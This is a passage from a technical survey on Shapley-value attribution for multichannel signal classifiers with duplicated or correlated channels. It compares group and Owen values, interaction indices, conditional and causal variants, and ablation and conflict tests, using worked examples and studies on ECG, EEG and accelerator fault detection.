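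where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features. If model A's top channel is an exact copy of model B's, their agreement at $k=1$ is 0, even if the models make the same prediction on every recording.

In the following invented example, channels 1 and 2 are copies of each other, and a researcher has trained models A and B with four seeds each. The numbers are shares of total attribution, averaged over the same 200 recordings. All SHAP values are positive to keep the arithmetic simple.

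| Model and channels | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, channel 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| B, channel 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| A, channels 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| B, channels 1 and 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A figure with run 1 of A and run 3 of B would suggest that A relies on channel 1 about three times as much as B does. A figure with run 2 of each would suggest that B relies on it more. The means differ by only 0.02, and the standard error of that difference due to the seeds is about 0.11, so there is no evidence of a difference in channel 1.

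The means for both copies together differ by 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.01, so A gives more weight to the shared signal than B does. Mapping more recordings from a single run of each model couldn't have established this, because each model's maps would all come from the same starting weights.

Even this result doesn't mean that A learned more. Other channels receive 40% of the attribution in B's map, compared with 20% in A's, and B may have learned something useful from them. Accuracy on new recordings would show which model is better at the task, but not whether the shared signal is the reason.

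Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, and several of the items would prevent the problems described here. They ask authors to state which output they explain, what counts as a feature, which background and value function they use, and whether they normalised, clipped, smoothed or thresholded the values before drawing them. Authors who use sampled methods should also report the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance. The checklist also includes the result of at least one sanity check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and a note of known problems such as correlated features.

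When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and backgrounds, and then measuring the estimation error. A study should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. By this standard, the conflict between wrists and hips on the Military Press data isn't yet a finding about the two classifiers.

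The checklist covers maps of one model, so it leaves out how authors chose their examples and which seeds they used for the training runs, both of which matter when comparing models. The seeds it mentions are the explainer's. Sarpong and Commey recognise that a trained model is only one possible result of its training procedure, but they list how to include this uncertainty in a map as an open problem. Until there is a better solution, authors can at least publish the maps from every run.

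## Which forms of the Shapley value handle correlated channels better?

Treating duplicated channels as a single player restores the importance rank of the signal they share, and reporting joint effects separately shows whether a model needs every copy or only one. Other variants change which recordings the calculation uses, or attribute the output to sources, frequencies or shapes instead of channels. But exact copies never differ in the data, so every variant must either leave out how the model behaves when they do or use artificial recordings to test it.

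### One value for a whole group

A group value is the Shapley value of a set of channels that enters and leaves the game together. If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the groups, the new game has $m$ players, and a set $A$ of them is worth

$$v^{\mathcal P}(A)=v\Bigl(\bigcup_{j\in A}S_j\Bigr).$$

*groupShapley* (2021) explains predictions in this way. In the earlier example of four averaged copies and a weaker fifth channel, each copy received 0.25 and the fifth channel 0.4. When the four copies are grouped as one player, that player receives 1, so the shared signal ranks first. It also ranks first if the model takes the whole signal from one copy.

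Aas and colleagues proposed instead computing a value for each channel and then adding up the values within each group. The two methods give the same result for a model without joint effects, but can differ for a model with them. The table shows this with SHAP values for three models that detect a spike in two duplicated channels while an independent third channel is on. The input is $(1,1,1)$ and the reference is all zeros.

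| Model | SHAP values | Sum for the copies | Group value of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_3$ | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(x_1\text{ OR }x_2)\,x_3$ | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $(x_1\text{ AND }x_2)\,x_3$ | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The three models make the same prediction on every real recording. Their sums differ because ordinary SHAP also runs them on recordings in which the copies disagree. Computing the group value never involves such recordings, because both copies switch from the background to their real values together.

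*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves the general case, that interventional and conditional SHAP give the same group values if the groups are independent of one another. Groups in a real recording are rarely independent. The limb and chest leads of an ECG, for example, record the same heart, so the two forms of SHAP can still give different values for these groups.

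Grouping also reduces the number of values of $v$ to compute from $2^n$ to $2^m$. With the six limb leads as one player and each chest lead as its own player, a 12-lead ECG needs 128 values instead of 4,096.

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested how much grouping stabilizes Shapley values. They generated two almost identical inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, an independent third input, $x_3$, and a target of $3x_2x_3$ plus a little noise. A model that follows this formula exactly ignores $x_1$. They trained five boosted-tree models on versions of the data with slightly different noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$. All five predicted well, with a typical distance of 0.056 to 0.071 from the formula's output. But their interventional values for $x_1$ differed from the formula's by 0.067 to 0.674, depending on the model. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one group, the group's values differed from the formula's by only 0.027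 to 0.044.

They found the same change in ranking on real data about credit card defaults. The customer's credit limit ranked above each of six monthly bill amounts but below the six bills as a group. Both experiments used tables of separate cases, not recordings.

A group value doesn't show how much the model relies on each channel in the group. In the earlier example, the pair of channels has a value of 1/2 for all four spike-detecting models, including the one that uses only channel 1.

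### The Owen value

The Owen value keeps the groups but also gives each channel its own value. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive directly after one another. For channel $i$, the formula that Miroshnikov and colleagues give is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\bigl[v(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all orders that keep each group together, and $B_\pi$ is the set of channels that come before $i$ in $\pi$.

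Putting B and its copy in one group removes the distortion in the earlier example, where adding an exact copy of B raised A's conditional value from 0.25 to 0.267 and lowered B's total from 0.15 to 0.133. A gets 0.25 again, and B and its copy each get 0.075. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value for such cases, where several signals belong to what it calls one evidence channel.

Within a group, however, the channels still share credit as they do in SHAP. The four averaged copies again get 0.25 each, so a chart of single channels ranks the fifth channel first. If a recording has only two channels and both are in one group, the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value, and it can't distinguish the OR, average and AND models.

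How much computation Owen values save depends on how the leads are grouped. With the limb leads in one group and the chest leads in another, computing exact Owen values for all twelve leads requires 252 values of $v$. If each chest lead is its own group instead, the computation requires all 4,096. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the method to groups inside groups and applies it to images, where the hierarchy avoids many evaluations.

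*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) also uses Owen values on time series, to explain forecasts of electricity demand. It treats past demand as one player alongside the other inputs, then divides that player's value among seven days. This grouping keeps a week of similar measurements from counting as seven separate players, but it doesn't address overlap between channels.

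*GRAIL* applies Owen groups to multichannel signals. Its players are features that describe regions of the signal, and a generator rebuilds each region from its features. The values of a channel's regions add up to the channel's value. The generator uses only the region's own channel, because it is meant to avoid jumps at the region's edges. With the default interventional draws, a rebuilt stretch of lead III can therefore violate the relation III = II − I, which holds in any real ECG.

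### Who decides which channels belong together?

Groups can come from the sensor layout, such as the limb leads of an ECG or the joints of one arm, or from a clustering algorithm that repeatedly merges the most closely related channels. Miroshnikov and colleagues recommend using the maximal information coefficient (MIC) to measure how closely channels are related. The MIC runs from 0 to 1 and detects curved relationships as well as straight ones.

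They compared MIC with ordinary correlation on seven variables in three known groups. The first group contained a random number and noisy versions of its square, sine and half. The second contained the two coordinates of points near a circle, and the third contained a single independent variable. With the same cut-off, MIC recovered all three groups, while correlation joined only the number and its half.

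Measures that compare channels in pairs can miss overlap among many channels. Suppose 64 electrodes carry independent signals of equal variance, and a researcher subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one. Any 63 channels now determine the remaining one exactly, but the correlation between any two is only −1/63, or about −0.016. Clustering by pairwise correlation would leave every channel separate. When processing creates the overlap, its formulas are a better guide than statistics.

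The choice of groups can also change the values of channels outside them. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$, an all-zero reference and the input $(1,1,1)$, each channel gets 1/3. If channels 1 and 2 form a group, the group gets 1/2 and channel 3 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A group value is therefore hard to interpret without the full list of groups.

Larger groups tend to make the values steadier but less detailed. On the credit data, Miroshnikov and colleagues compared two models at several cut-offs. With 20 variables in six groups, the models' group values differed about as much as their predictions did. A single group of all the variables would be perfectly stable for models with equal predictions, but its value would only be the prediction minus the baseline.

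### Reporting joint effects separately

An interaction index measures what two channels contribute together beyond their separate contributions. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula for the Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

A positive index means that the channels add more together than separately, and a negative one means that they are redundant. With only two channels, the index is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$. For the four spike-detecting models, interventional values with real recordings as the background give:

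| Model | Interventional SHAP | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1/2, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | (1/4, 1/4) | −1/2 |
| average | (1/4, 1/4) | 0 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | (1/4, 1/4) | +1/2 |

The index distinguishes the three models that SHAP could not tell apart, and the SHAP values distinguish $x_1$ from the average. The index also shows what happens if one sensor fails, since the OR model can lose either channel and the AND model needs both. With two players, the SHAP values and the index together determine the whole game except the baseline, since channel 1 alone adds $\phi_1-\tfrac12I_{12}$.

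This works only with interventional values. Under conditional SHAP, either channel is enough to predict the output of any of the four models, so the index is −1/2 for all of them, even the one that ignores channel 2. The index then reflects redundancy in the data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) stresses the need to distinguish redundant interactions from synergistic ones when inputs are correlated.

A model can have joint effects even when its index is zero. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets the index as synergy minus redundancy, so it shows only which of the two is larger. For example, if one branch of a network computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$ and another computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, the average of their outputs is exactly the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the branches' indices cancel.

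The index also moves closer to zero as the number of copies grows. For an OR model with $n$ copies, each pair gets $-\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}$, which is −1/2 for two copies but only −1/18 for ten. The AND model's index shrinks in the same way. A small index between two channels may therefore be part of a large joint effect among many channels, which only indices for larger sets would show.

The software library *shapiq* (2024) estimates interactions among sets of any size, but the complexity grows with the size. Twelve ECG leads have 66 pairs. Dividing each lead into ten segments gives 120 players and 7,140 pairs, too many to draw as an overlay. The Shapley interaction index also loses the efficiency property beyond single players, so its values no longer add up to the prediction (*Faith-Shap*, 2022). The related Shapley Taylor index keeps this property. To keep the number of pairs small, one could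 first use groups as players and then compute the index only within an important group.

### Do better conditional estimates help?

A common way to estimate conditional SHAP is to assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, as Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, do for one of their datasets. The expected value of the missing inputs $\bar S$ is then

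$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S),$$

where $\mu$ contains the averages and $\Sigma$ the covariances.

This formula fails when $S$ contains two identical channels, or any three limb leads of an ECG at the same moment, because $\Sigma_{SS}$ then has no inverse. The software then has to drop a channel, add a little artificial noise or use a substitute for the inverse. Long recordings are also a problem, because the 945 cells of a UWAVE recording have about 447,000 distinct variances and covariances to estimate.

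More flexible estimators use generative networks or train a second model to predict the classifier's output from partial inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no rigorous error bounds for these methods.

Better estimates bring the values closer to the exact conditional SHAP values, but they don't change what conditional SHAP measures. When two channels are exact copies, even a perfect estimate gives all four spike-detecting models the map (1/4, 1/4).

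### Using only realistic splices

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise between the two forms. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills the missing inputs from the background as interventional SHAP does, but discards any result outside a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal Z\bigr].$$

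The notation $do(X_S=x_S)$ means setting the known inputs to their values instead of observing them. In practice, the method trains a classifier to recognise realistic inputs and ignores the splices that the classifier rejects. Apart from training this classifier, the method needs about as much computation as interventional SHAP.

Taufiq and colleagues compared interventional SHAP, ManifoldShap and conditional SHAP on the model $f=x_1$, whose two inputs had a correlation of 0.85. Across 500 predictions, the unused $x_2$ got the larger value in no cases with interventional SHAP, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional SHAP. They then added $5x_2$ to the model's output, but only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the data. Interventional SHAP now ranked $x_2$ first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%.

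At a correlation of 0.85, the compromise works fairly well. With exact copies, it becomes conditional SHAP and gives the same map for all four models. For example, if channel 1 is known to contain a spike, the background produces the pairs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the method discards the first. For continuous signals, a random splice almost never reproduces an exact copy, so there may be nothing left to average unless $\mathcal Z$ allows some mismatch. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the values reflect the model's causal behaviour less well when realistic inputs fill only a thin part of the space, as with the twelve leads of an ECG. Their experiments on real data used tables about crime.

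### Separating the model from the data

Michiels and colleagues split each conditional SHAP value into two parts. Suppose the channels in $S$ are known and channel $i$ is added next. The model part is the change in output from setting $x_i$ while the remaining channels stay as predicted from $S$ alone. The dependence part is the further change when the predictions for those channels also use $x_i$. Averaging each part over all orders in which channels can be added gives two numbers per channel, which sum to its conditional SHAP value.

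In their example, a model predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record alone, but race and record agree in 70% of cases. If both inputs and the prediction are 1, the record gets 0.4, all in the model part, and race gets 0.1, all in the dependence part. This split lets a defendant see that the model doesn't use race directly and a researcher see that race is still informative about the output.

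Applying the definition to the four spike-detecting models separates all of them:

| Model | Conditional SHAP | Model part | Dependence part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 0) | (0, 1/4) |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |
| average | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/8, 1/8) | (1/8, 1/8) |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The last row is easy to misread because a model part of zero doesn't prove that a channel is unused, even though an unused channel always has a model part of zero. In the AND model, setting one channel has no effect on average until the other is known, and by then both are already known from the data.

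The method requires the same conditional distributions as conditional SHAP. It also needs a separate round of sampled orderings, because the regression that makes KernelSHAP efficient can't calculate the parts. Since the model part is calculated from unrealistic splices, it still depends on how the model responds to inputs unlike those in its training data. Michiels and colleagues tested the method on tabular data on house prices and forest fires.

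### What causal knowledge adds

Causal Shapley values replace the conditional average with $v(S)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$ and use a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs influence which. Setting an input then changes the inputs it influences but not the ones that influence it. Michiels and colleagues also describe Shapley flow, which assigns credit to each arrow in the graph instead of to each input.

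If channel 1 drives channel 2, setting channel 1 to 1 also sets channel 2 to 1, but not the other way round. The AND model's map then changes from (1/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 0). If channel 2 drives channel 1 instead, the map becomes (0, 1/2). The model is symmetric in the two channels, so the causal graph alone determines which one gets the credit.

Most duplicated sensors don't affect each other. Two ECG electrodes record the same heart, and two scalp electrodes record the same brain source. Setting one electrode's reading wouldn't change the other's, so the causal Shapley values are the same as the interventional ones. An exception is a recorder that measures leads I and II and computes the other four limb leads from them. In that case the causal directions are known, and causal Shapley values would give leads I and II credit even for a model that uses only lead III.

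Asymmetric Shapley values also use causal knowledge, but they do so by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives up the symmetry property. With conditional averages and channel 1 first, all four spike-detecting models get attributions of (1/2, 0), including one that reads only channel 2. The map therefore shows where the information entered the recording rather than which channel the model reads.

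Data markets face a related problem because they pay sellers according to the Shapley values of their data. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, describe two sellers with identical data who each earn half of the revenue. If one submits a second copy under a false name, their share rises to two thirds. An earlier remedy penalises similar data but leaves some of the revenue unallocated, so a SHAP map that used it would lose the efficiency property. Falconer and colleagues replace conditional values with interventional ones and prove that this makes their market's payments robust to copying.

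### Explaining sources instead of channels

Another approach rewrites the recording in terms of quantities that don't overlap. Two exact copies can be described by their average $s$ and their difference $d$, so that $x_1=s+d/2$ and $x_2=s-d/2$. In every real recording $d$ is zero, so it gets no credit and $s$ gets all of it. The four spike-detecting models then have the same map, and the calculation never uses an impossible recording. The result is the group value again, which doesn't show which copy the model reads.

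Channels that overlap only partly can be rewritten in many ways. In the earlier ECG example, lead I was 0.5 mV, lead II was 1.2 mV and lead III was 0.7 mV, and four models that all output lead III's value had different maps. If leads I and II are the only players and the software computes the other limb leads from them, every model's map assigns −0.5 to lead I and 1.2 to lead II. If the players are leads II and III, every map assigns 0 to lead II and 0.7 to lead III. The four models now have the same map, but that map depends on which two leads the researcher picked.

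For brain recordings, independent component analysis likewise looks for an unmixing matrix $W$ that turns the channels $x$ into components $s=Wx$ that are as independent as possible. If $W$ is invertible, SHAP can explain $f(W^{-1}s)$ with the components as players. If the components are fully independent, interventional and conditional SHAP agree. But for normally distributed signals, many matrices produce equally independent components, and the attributions change with the matrix.

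Reconstructing sources inside the brain also usually leaves part of the recording unexplained. That remainder must also be a player, or the Shapley values won't add up to the prediction. A large value for a source in the motor cortex depends on the classifier, the model of the head and the method used to choose among the sources that fit the same scalp voltages.

### Explaining frequencies

A virtual inspection layer lets an attribution method assign credit to frequency bands without retraining the network. The layer is an inverse Fourier transform placed in front of the network. It takes the signal's spectrum as input and passes the original signal to the network, so the predictions stay the same. This suits a classifier that responds to a rhythm wherever it occurs in the signal, because a map over time can be misleading for such a classifier.

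Transforming the channels to the frequency domain doesn't remove the overlap between them. Identical signals have identical spectra, and a linear relation such as ECG lead III = II − I holds at every frequency. To avoid splitting credit between copies of a signal, each player has to contain the same frequency band from all of them.

*Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a frequency method for multichannel EEG that uses a learned mask instead of Shapley values. The mask gives each part of the spectrum a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains. A second network supplies the replacement and is trained to make it resemble recordings from the most similar person in the training data. Training aims to replace as much of the spectrum as possible while keeping the prediction the same.

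Wang and colleagues argue that changing one band at a time, as earlier studies did, misses effects that depend on several bands. A mask that changes all the bands together can capture these effects. But a mask that keeps as little as possible can be misleading when channels are duplicated. If a model computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$, one copy is enough to preserve the prediction, so the mask may mark the other as unimportant. Nothing in the model determines which copy the mask keeps.

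### Explaining learned shapes

ShapeX, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, introduced, uses shapes as players. It works in four steps:

1. It learns a small set of shapelets, short patterns that help distinguish the classes.
2. It slides each shapelet along a recording and marks the stretches where the match is strong.
3. It treats each marked stretch as a player, and replaces an absent one with a straight line between its endpoints.
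4. It computes Shapley values from the classifier's outputs, using only combinations of connected stretches to save time.

Huang and colleagues used ECG recordings with marked heartbeats to score how well the maps ranked the marked time points above the others. A perfect score is 1. ShapeX scored 0.72 and the best competing method 0.66. Replacing absent stretches with zeros instead of straight lines lowered ShapeX's score to 0.71. Removing the part of the training that keeps the shapelets different from one another lowered it to 0.37.

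In tests on two other datasets, equal-length segments did worse than the learned ones. Papadeas and colleagues had found equal segments as good as more elaborate ones, but they mostly compared general algorithms that detect changes in the signal, whereas ShapeX learns its shapes from the class labels. Using the labels may explain the advantage, but it also mixes information about the data into the map. The labels determine which stretches can receive credit, so the classifier determines only how much each one gets. If the classifier relies on something that none of the shapelets match, no player in the map represents it.

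Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX only on single-channel series, including 112 datasets from a public archive, and left multichannel series to future work. Running ShapeX separately on each channel would find the same shape in every copy and split the credit among the copies, as before. A shapelet that spans all the copies would avoid this split, but its score would be another group value and wouldn't show which channel the classifier uses.

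## Which experiments on the inputs show what the model relies on?

The most direct test is to remove each duplicated channel separately, then together, and compare how far the output falls. This distinguishes all four spike-detecting models, three of which had the same SHAP map. Other tests give the channels conflicting signals, deliberately add a copy of a channel, or look for the smallest input change that alters the prediction. Retraining without a channel takes far more computation and measures what information the data contain, not what the original model relies on.

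### Remove each channel, then both

Suppose both sensors registered a spike, so the input is $(1,1)$, and we replace a channel by setting it to 0. Let $D_1$ be the drop in the model's output when we replace only channel 1, $D_2$ the drop when we replace only channel 2, and $D_{12}$ the drop when we replace both.

| Model | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_{12}$ | SHAP, zero reference | What the drops mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
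| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | only channel 1 matters |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | either channel is enough |
| average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | the channels add up |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | the model needs both |

SHAP with an all-zero reference uses exactly the same four outputs of the model. In terms of the drops, channel 1's value is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(D_1-D_2+D_{12}).$$

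The map therefore depends only on the joint drop and the difference between the single drops. Single drops of (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1) all have a difference of zero, so they give the same map for a given joint drop. Ablation takes no more computation than SHAP here, and it gives the separate drops that SHAP combines. The quantity $D_1+D_2-D_{12}$ is the interaction index for this reference. If all three drops are zero, the model either does not use the signal or gets it from a third copy.

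An ablation can lower a score because the model relied on the channel, or because the ablation destroyed information that no model could do without. For image classifiers, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) found that convolutional networks lost more accuracy when shape was distorted than when texture was blurred. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues estimated how much each distortion reduced the differences between categories in the images themselves, then compared the two at equal reductions. In that comparison, all five networks lost more accuracy from blurring texture than from distorting shape.

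When two channels are exact copies, removing only one destroys no information, since the other still contains the whole signal. Any fall in performance therefore comes from how the model uses its inputs.

Ablation on a single recording can still mislead. In the model $x_1-x_2$, channel 2 is a suppressor that cancels noise. In the recording with a noise of 2, removing channel 2 raises the output from 1 to 3, which looks like an improvement. Over many recordings, however, removing it lowers accuracy to 69%, as calculated earlier, and removing channel 1 or both channels lowers it to 50%. It is therefore best to report the change in accuracy over a test set as well as the change in output. Ablation also can't show whether a channel contains the class signal or only cancels noise, because the model relies on it in both cases.

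### A fault detector with 14 channels

*Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators* (2026) applies both kinds of ablation to real recordings. Its networks detect early signs of faults in a particle accelerator's power supplies from 14 channels of currents, voltages and magnetic fluxes. The study trained four network designs on each of four parts of the accelerator, with 15 seeds. It then replaced channels with their training averages, which are zero after standardisation, and measured the fall in the area under the precision-recall curve. The networks averaged between 0.77 and 0.82 on this score, where 1 is perfect.

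The table gives the falls for the three magnetic flux channels. The designs differ in whether they combine the channels before, during or after filtering each signal over time.

| Design | A-Flux | B-Flux | C-Flux | Sum of the three | All three removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.273 |
| Filter first | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.217 | 0.320 | 0.326 |
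| Combine first | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.240 | 0.313 | 0.233 |
| Combine first, with attention | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.246 | 0.356 | 0.346 |

In the second and fourth designs, the falls in score from removing each channel alone add up to roughly the fall from removing all three, as they do for the average of two copies. In the other two designs, removing all three channels lowers the score no more than removing C-Flux alone. This resembles the AND model and would make sense if those networks compare the flux channels with one another, since changing one channel is enough to spoil a comparison. The score isn't additive, though, so this evidence is only suggestive. The results are also averages over many networks, so an engineer who wants to know about one particular detector has to ablate that detector.

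The six currents through the transistor switches show why single ablations aren't enough. Removing any one of them lowers the model's performance by at most 0.083, but removing all six lowers it by between 0.25 and 0.28.

Another channel, DV/DT, is the rate of change of the voltage channel Mod-V. Removing DV/DT lowers the score by only 0.03 to 0.06, and the study suggests that the networks may recover much of its information from Mod-V. Removing the two channels as a pair would have tested this idea, but neither ablation did so.

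The study also measured how well each channel alone separates faults from normal pulses. Mod-V separated every type of fault, yet all four designs lost more performance without C-Flux than without Mod-V.

### But such recordings never occur

The four models differ only on recordings in which the sensors' readings don't match, and the data contain none. The models' behaviour on such recordings still matters, because a detached sensor produces them.

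Missing signals are common in hospitals. *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes CARMEN, a network trained on recordings from operating rooms and intensive care. In four of the paper's prediction tasks, only 6% to 17% of patients had all four signals that the task could use.

A realistic failure can affect several channels at once. If the left-arm electrode of a 12-lead ECG comes loose, every lead is disturbed except lead II, the only one that doesn't use that electrode. To simulate this, one can change the left-arm voltage and recompute the leads. The identity III = II − I still holds, so a model that reads lead III and a model that computes II − I continue to agree. This test measures reliance on an electrode but can't show which lead the model reads.

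That distinction matters when some leads are missing and others aren't, such as when a 12-lead model runs on a watch that records only lead I. If the software sets the other leads to zero, the model that reads lead III outputs 0 and the model that computes II − I outputs minus lead I. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published networks on one or two leads after training them on 12. Six of the seven can't run without a filler, such as zeros, for the missing leads. On average, the networks lost between 12 and 35 percentage points of ROC-AUC.

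Some of that loss may come from the zeros themselves. Coppola and colleagues also built a network, RELAY, that can leave out a missing lead. When they filled the missing leads with zeros instead, it did 5.6 to 6.4 points worse. A drop in performance after zeroing a channel can therefore overstate how much the model relied on the signal. Repeating the ablation with other replacements, such as the same channel from a random recording, helps show by how much.

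Replacing a channel with the values expected from the remaining channels measures the model's reliance on information unique to that channel. If another channel is an exact copy, the replacement is identical to the original, so the test cannot detect any reliance on the channel. For standardised channels with a correlation of $r$, the replacement differs from the original by an amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At a correlation of 0.99 this is 0.14, compared with 1 for replacement by the average. Removing both copies and predicting them from the other channels can keep the inputs realistic without losing the test's power.

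Another option is to prepare the model for missing channels during training. *MedMamba* (2026), a classifier for medical signals, switches off whole channels at random and rescales the rest. This makes ablated recordings familiar, but it also changes what the model relies on. For a linear model with squared error, switching off each standardised channel with probability $p$ and dividing the rest by $1-p$ adds

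$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

to the average loss. This is a ridge penalty, which pushes the weights of two copies towards equality. If the target is the shared signal itself and $p=0.2$, both weights end at 0.44, whatever the seed, so a split such as 0.7 and 0.3 disappears.

### How many sets of channels?

Twelve leads give 12 single ablations, 66 pairs and 4,095 non-empty sets in total. Testing every set on 1,000 recordings takes about four million model runs, which is feasible for a small network but not for a large one. With hundreds of channels, there are too many sets to test them all.

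Testing channels only singly and in pairs takes few model runs but can miss redundancy. If a model needs just one of three identical channels, removing any one or two of them leaves its output unchanged. Starting with whole groups of channels that are likely to overlap, such as the six limb leads, is therefore better. If removing a group changes nothing, its members need no further tests unless another group could be supplying the same information. If the output falls, experimenters can then remove the members singly and in smaller sets. The six limb leads have only 63 non-empty subsets, so testing all of them is feasible.

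When the copies are interchangeable in principle, how many are removed is often more informative than which ones. With ten copies, an OR model works until all ten are removed, an AND model fails once any one is removed, and a majority vote fails somewhere in between. Testing up to 20 random sets of each size takes 161 ablations, compared with 1,023 for every possible set.

When CARMEN was used to detect low blood oxygen, removing any one of three breathing signals made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the three are redundant, which is plausible, but the result would be the same if the signals contributed little to the task, and the data included only 167 patients. Removing two or all three at once would help to distinguish these explanations. Lee and colleagues also retrained the final layer after each removal in this task, so the result shows more about the information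 in CARMEN's internal representation than about what one fixed classifier relies on.

### Giving the channels different classes

A conflict test puts the signal of one class in one channel and the signal of another class in that channel's copy. For the spike detectors, this adds nothing to a test that sets one channel to a neutral value, because 0 is both the neutral value and the value for "no spike". With other signals, a neutral value and contrary evidence have different effects.

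Suppose two channels carry the same signal, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a model classifies by the sign of $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$. At $(1,1)$, the output is 0.3 if channel 1 is replaced with 0, and 0.7 if channel 2 is. The predicted class doesn't change in either case, so accuracy wouldn't reveal any reliance on either channel. A conflict test gives the channels opposite values. The output is then 0.4 at $(1,-1)$ and −0.4 at $(-1,1)$, so the predicted class always matches channel 1. The same would happen with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, so the test shows which channel has more influence but can make a small difference look like total reliance on one channel.

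In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), Jiang and colleagues draw the same distinction for images, between the cue a network prefers when cues disagree and the cues it relies on for ordinary pictures. They measure both with four test sets: one in which an object and its texture match, one in which they conflict, and two in which one or the other is suppressed. They count choices of the object's class and the texture's class separately, because with more than two classes the classifier can choose neither. The same four test sets would work for a pair of channels.

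Sometimes the suspected cues don't fully explain a model's predictions. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to rely on ethnicity more than gender or age. But none of the three cues was enough to explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images in which the cues agreed, which suggests that they also used something the researchers hadn't listed. In a recording, the unlisted cue could be a third channel.

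One can build a conflict between channels from real recordings by replacing channel 2 with channel 2 from a recording of another class. The two recordings will also differ in timing, amplitude and noise, so the test needs a control that takes the replacement from another recording of the original class. If the control changes the output just as much, the change is probably due to the mismatch between the channels rather than the difference in class.

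### Planting a copy

Nobody knows in advance how a model divides its reliance among real channels, but adding a copy of one creates a test case in which part of the answer is known.

The cheapest version needs no training. Take a trained classifier $f$ with three channels and wrap it in a function $g$ that accepts a fourth, $c$, which is always a copy of channel 1. If $g$ ignores the copy, interventional SHAP has to give $c$ a value of zero, while conditional SHAP generally gives it some of channel 1's credit. A nonzero value means that the software uses conditional values or that its estimate is still noisy, and drawing more samples should reveal which. A second wrapper can use both copies equally:

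$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3,c)=f\bigl(\tfrac12(x_1+c),\,x_2,\,x_3\bigr).$$

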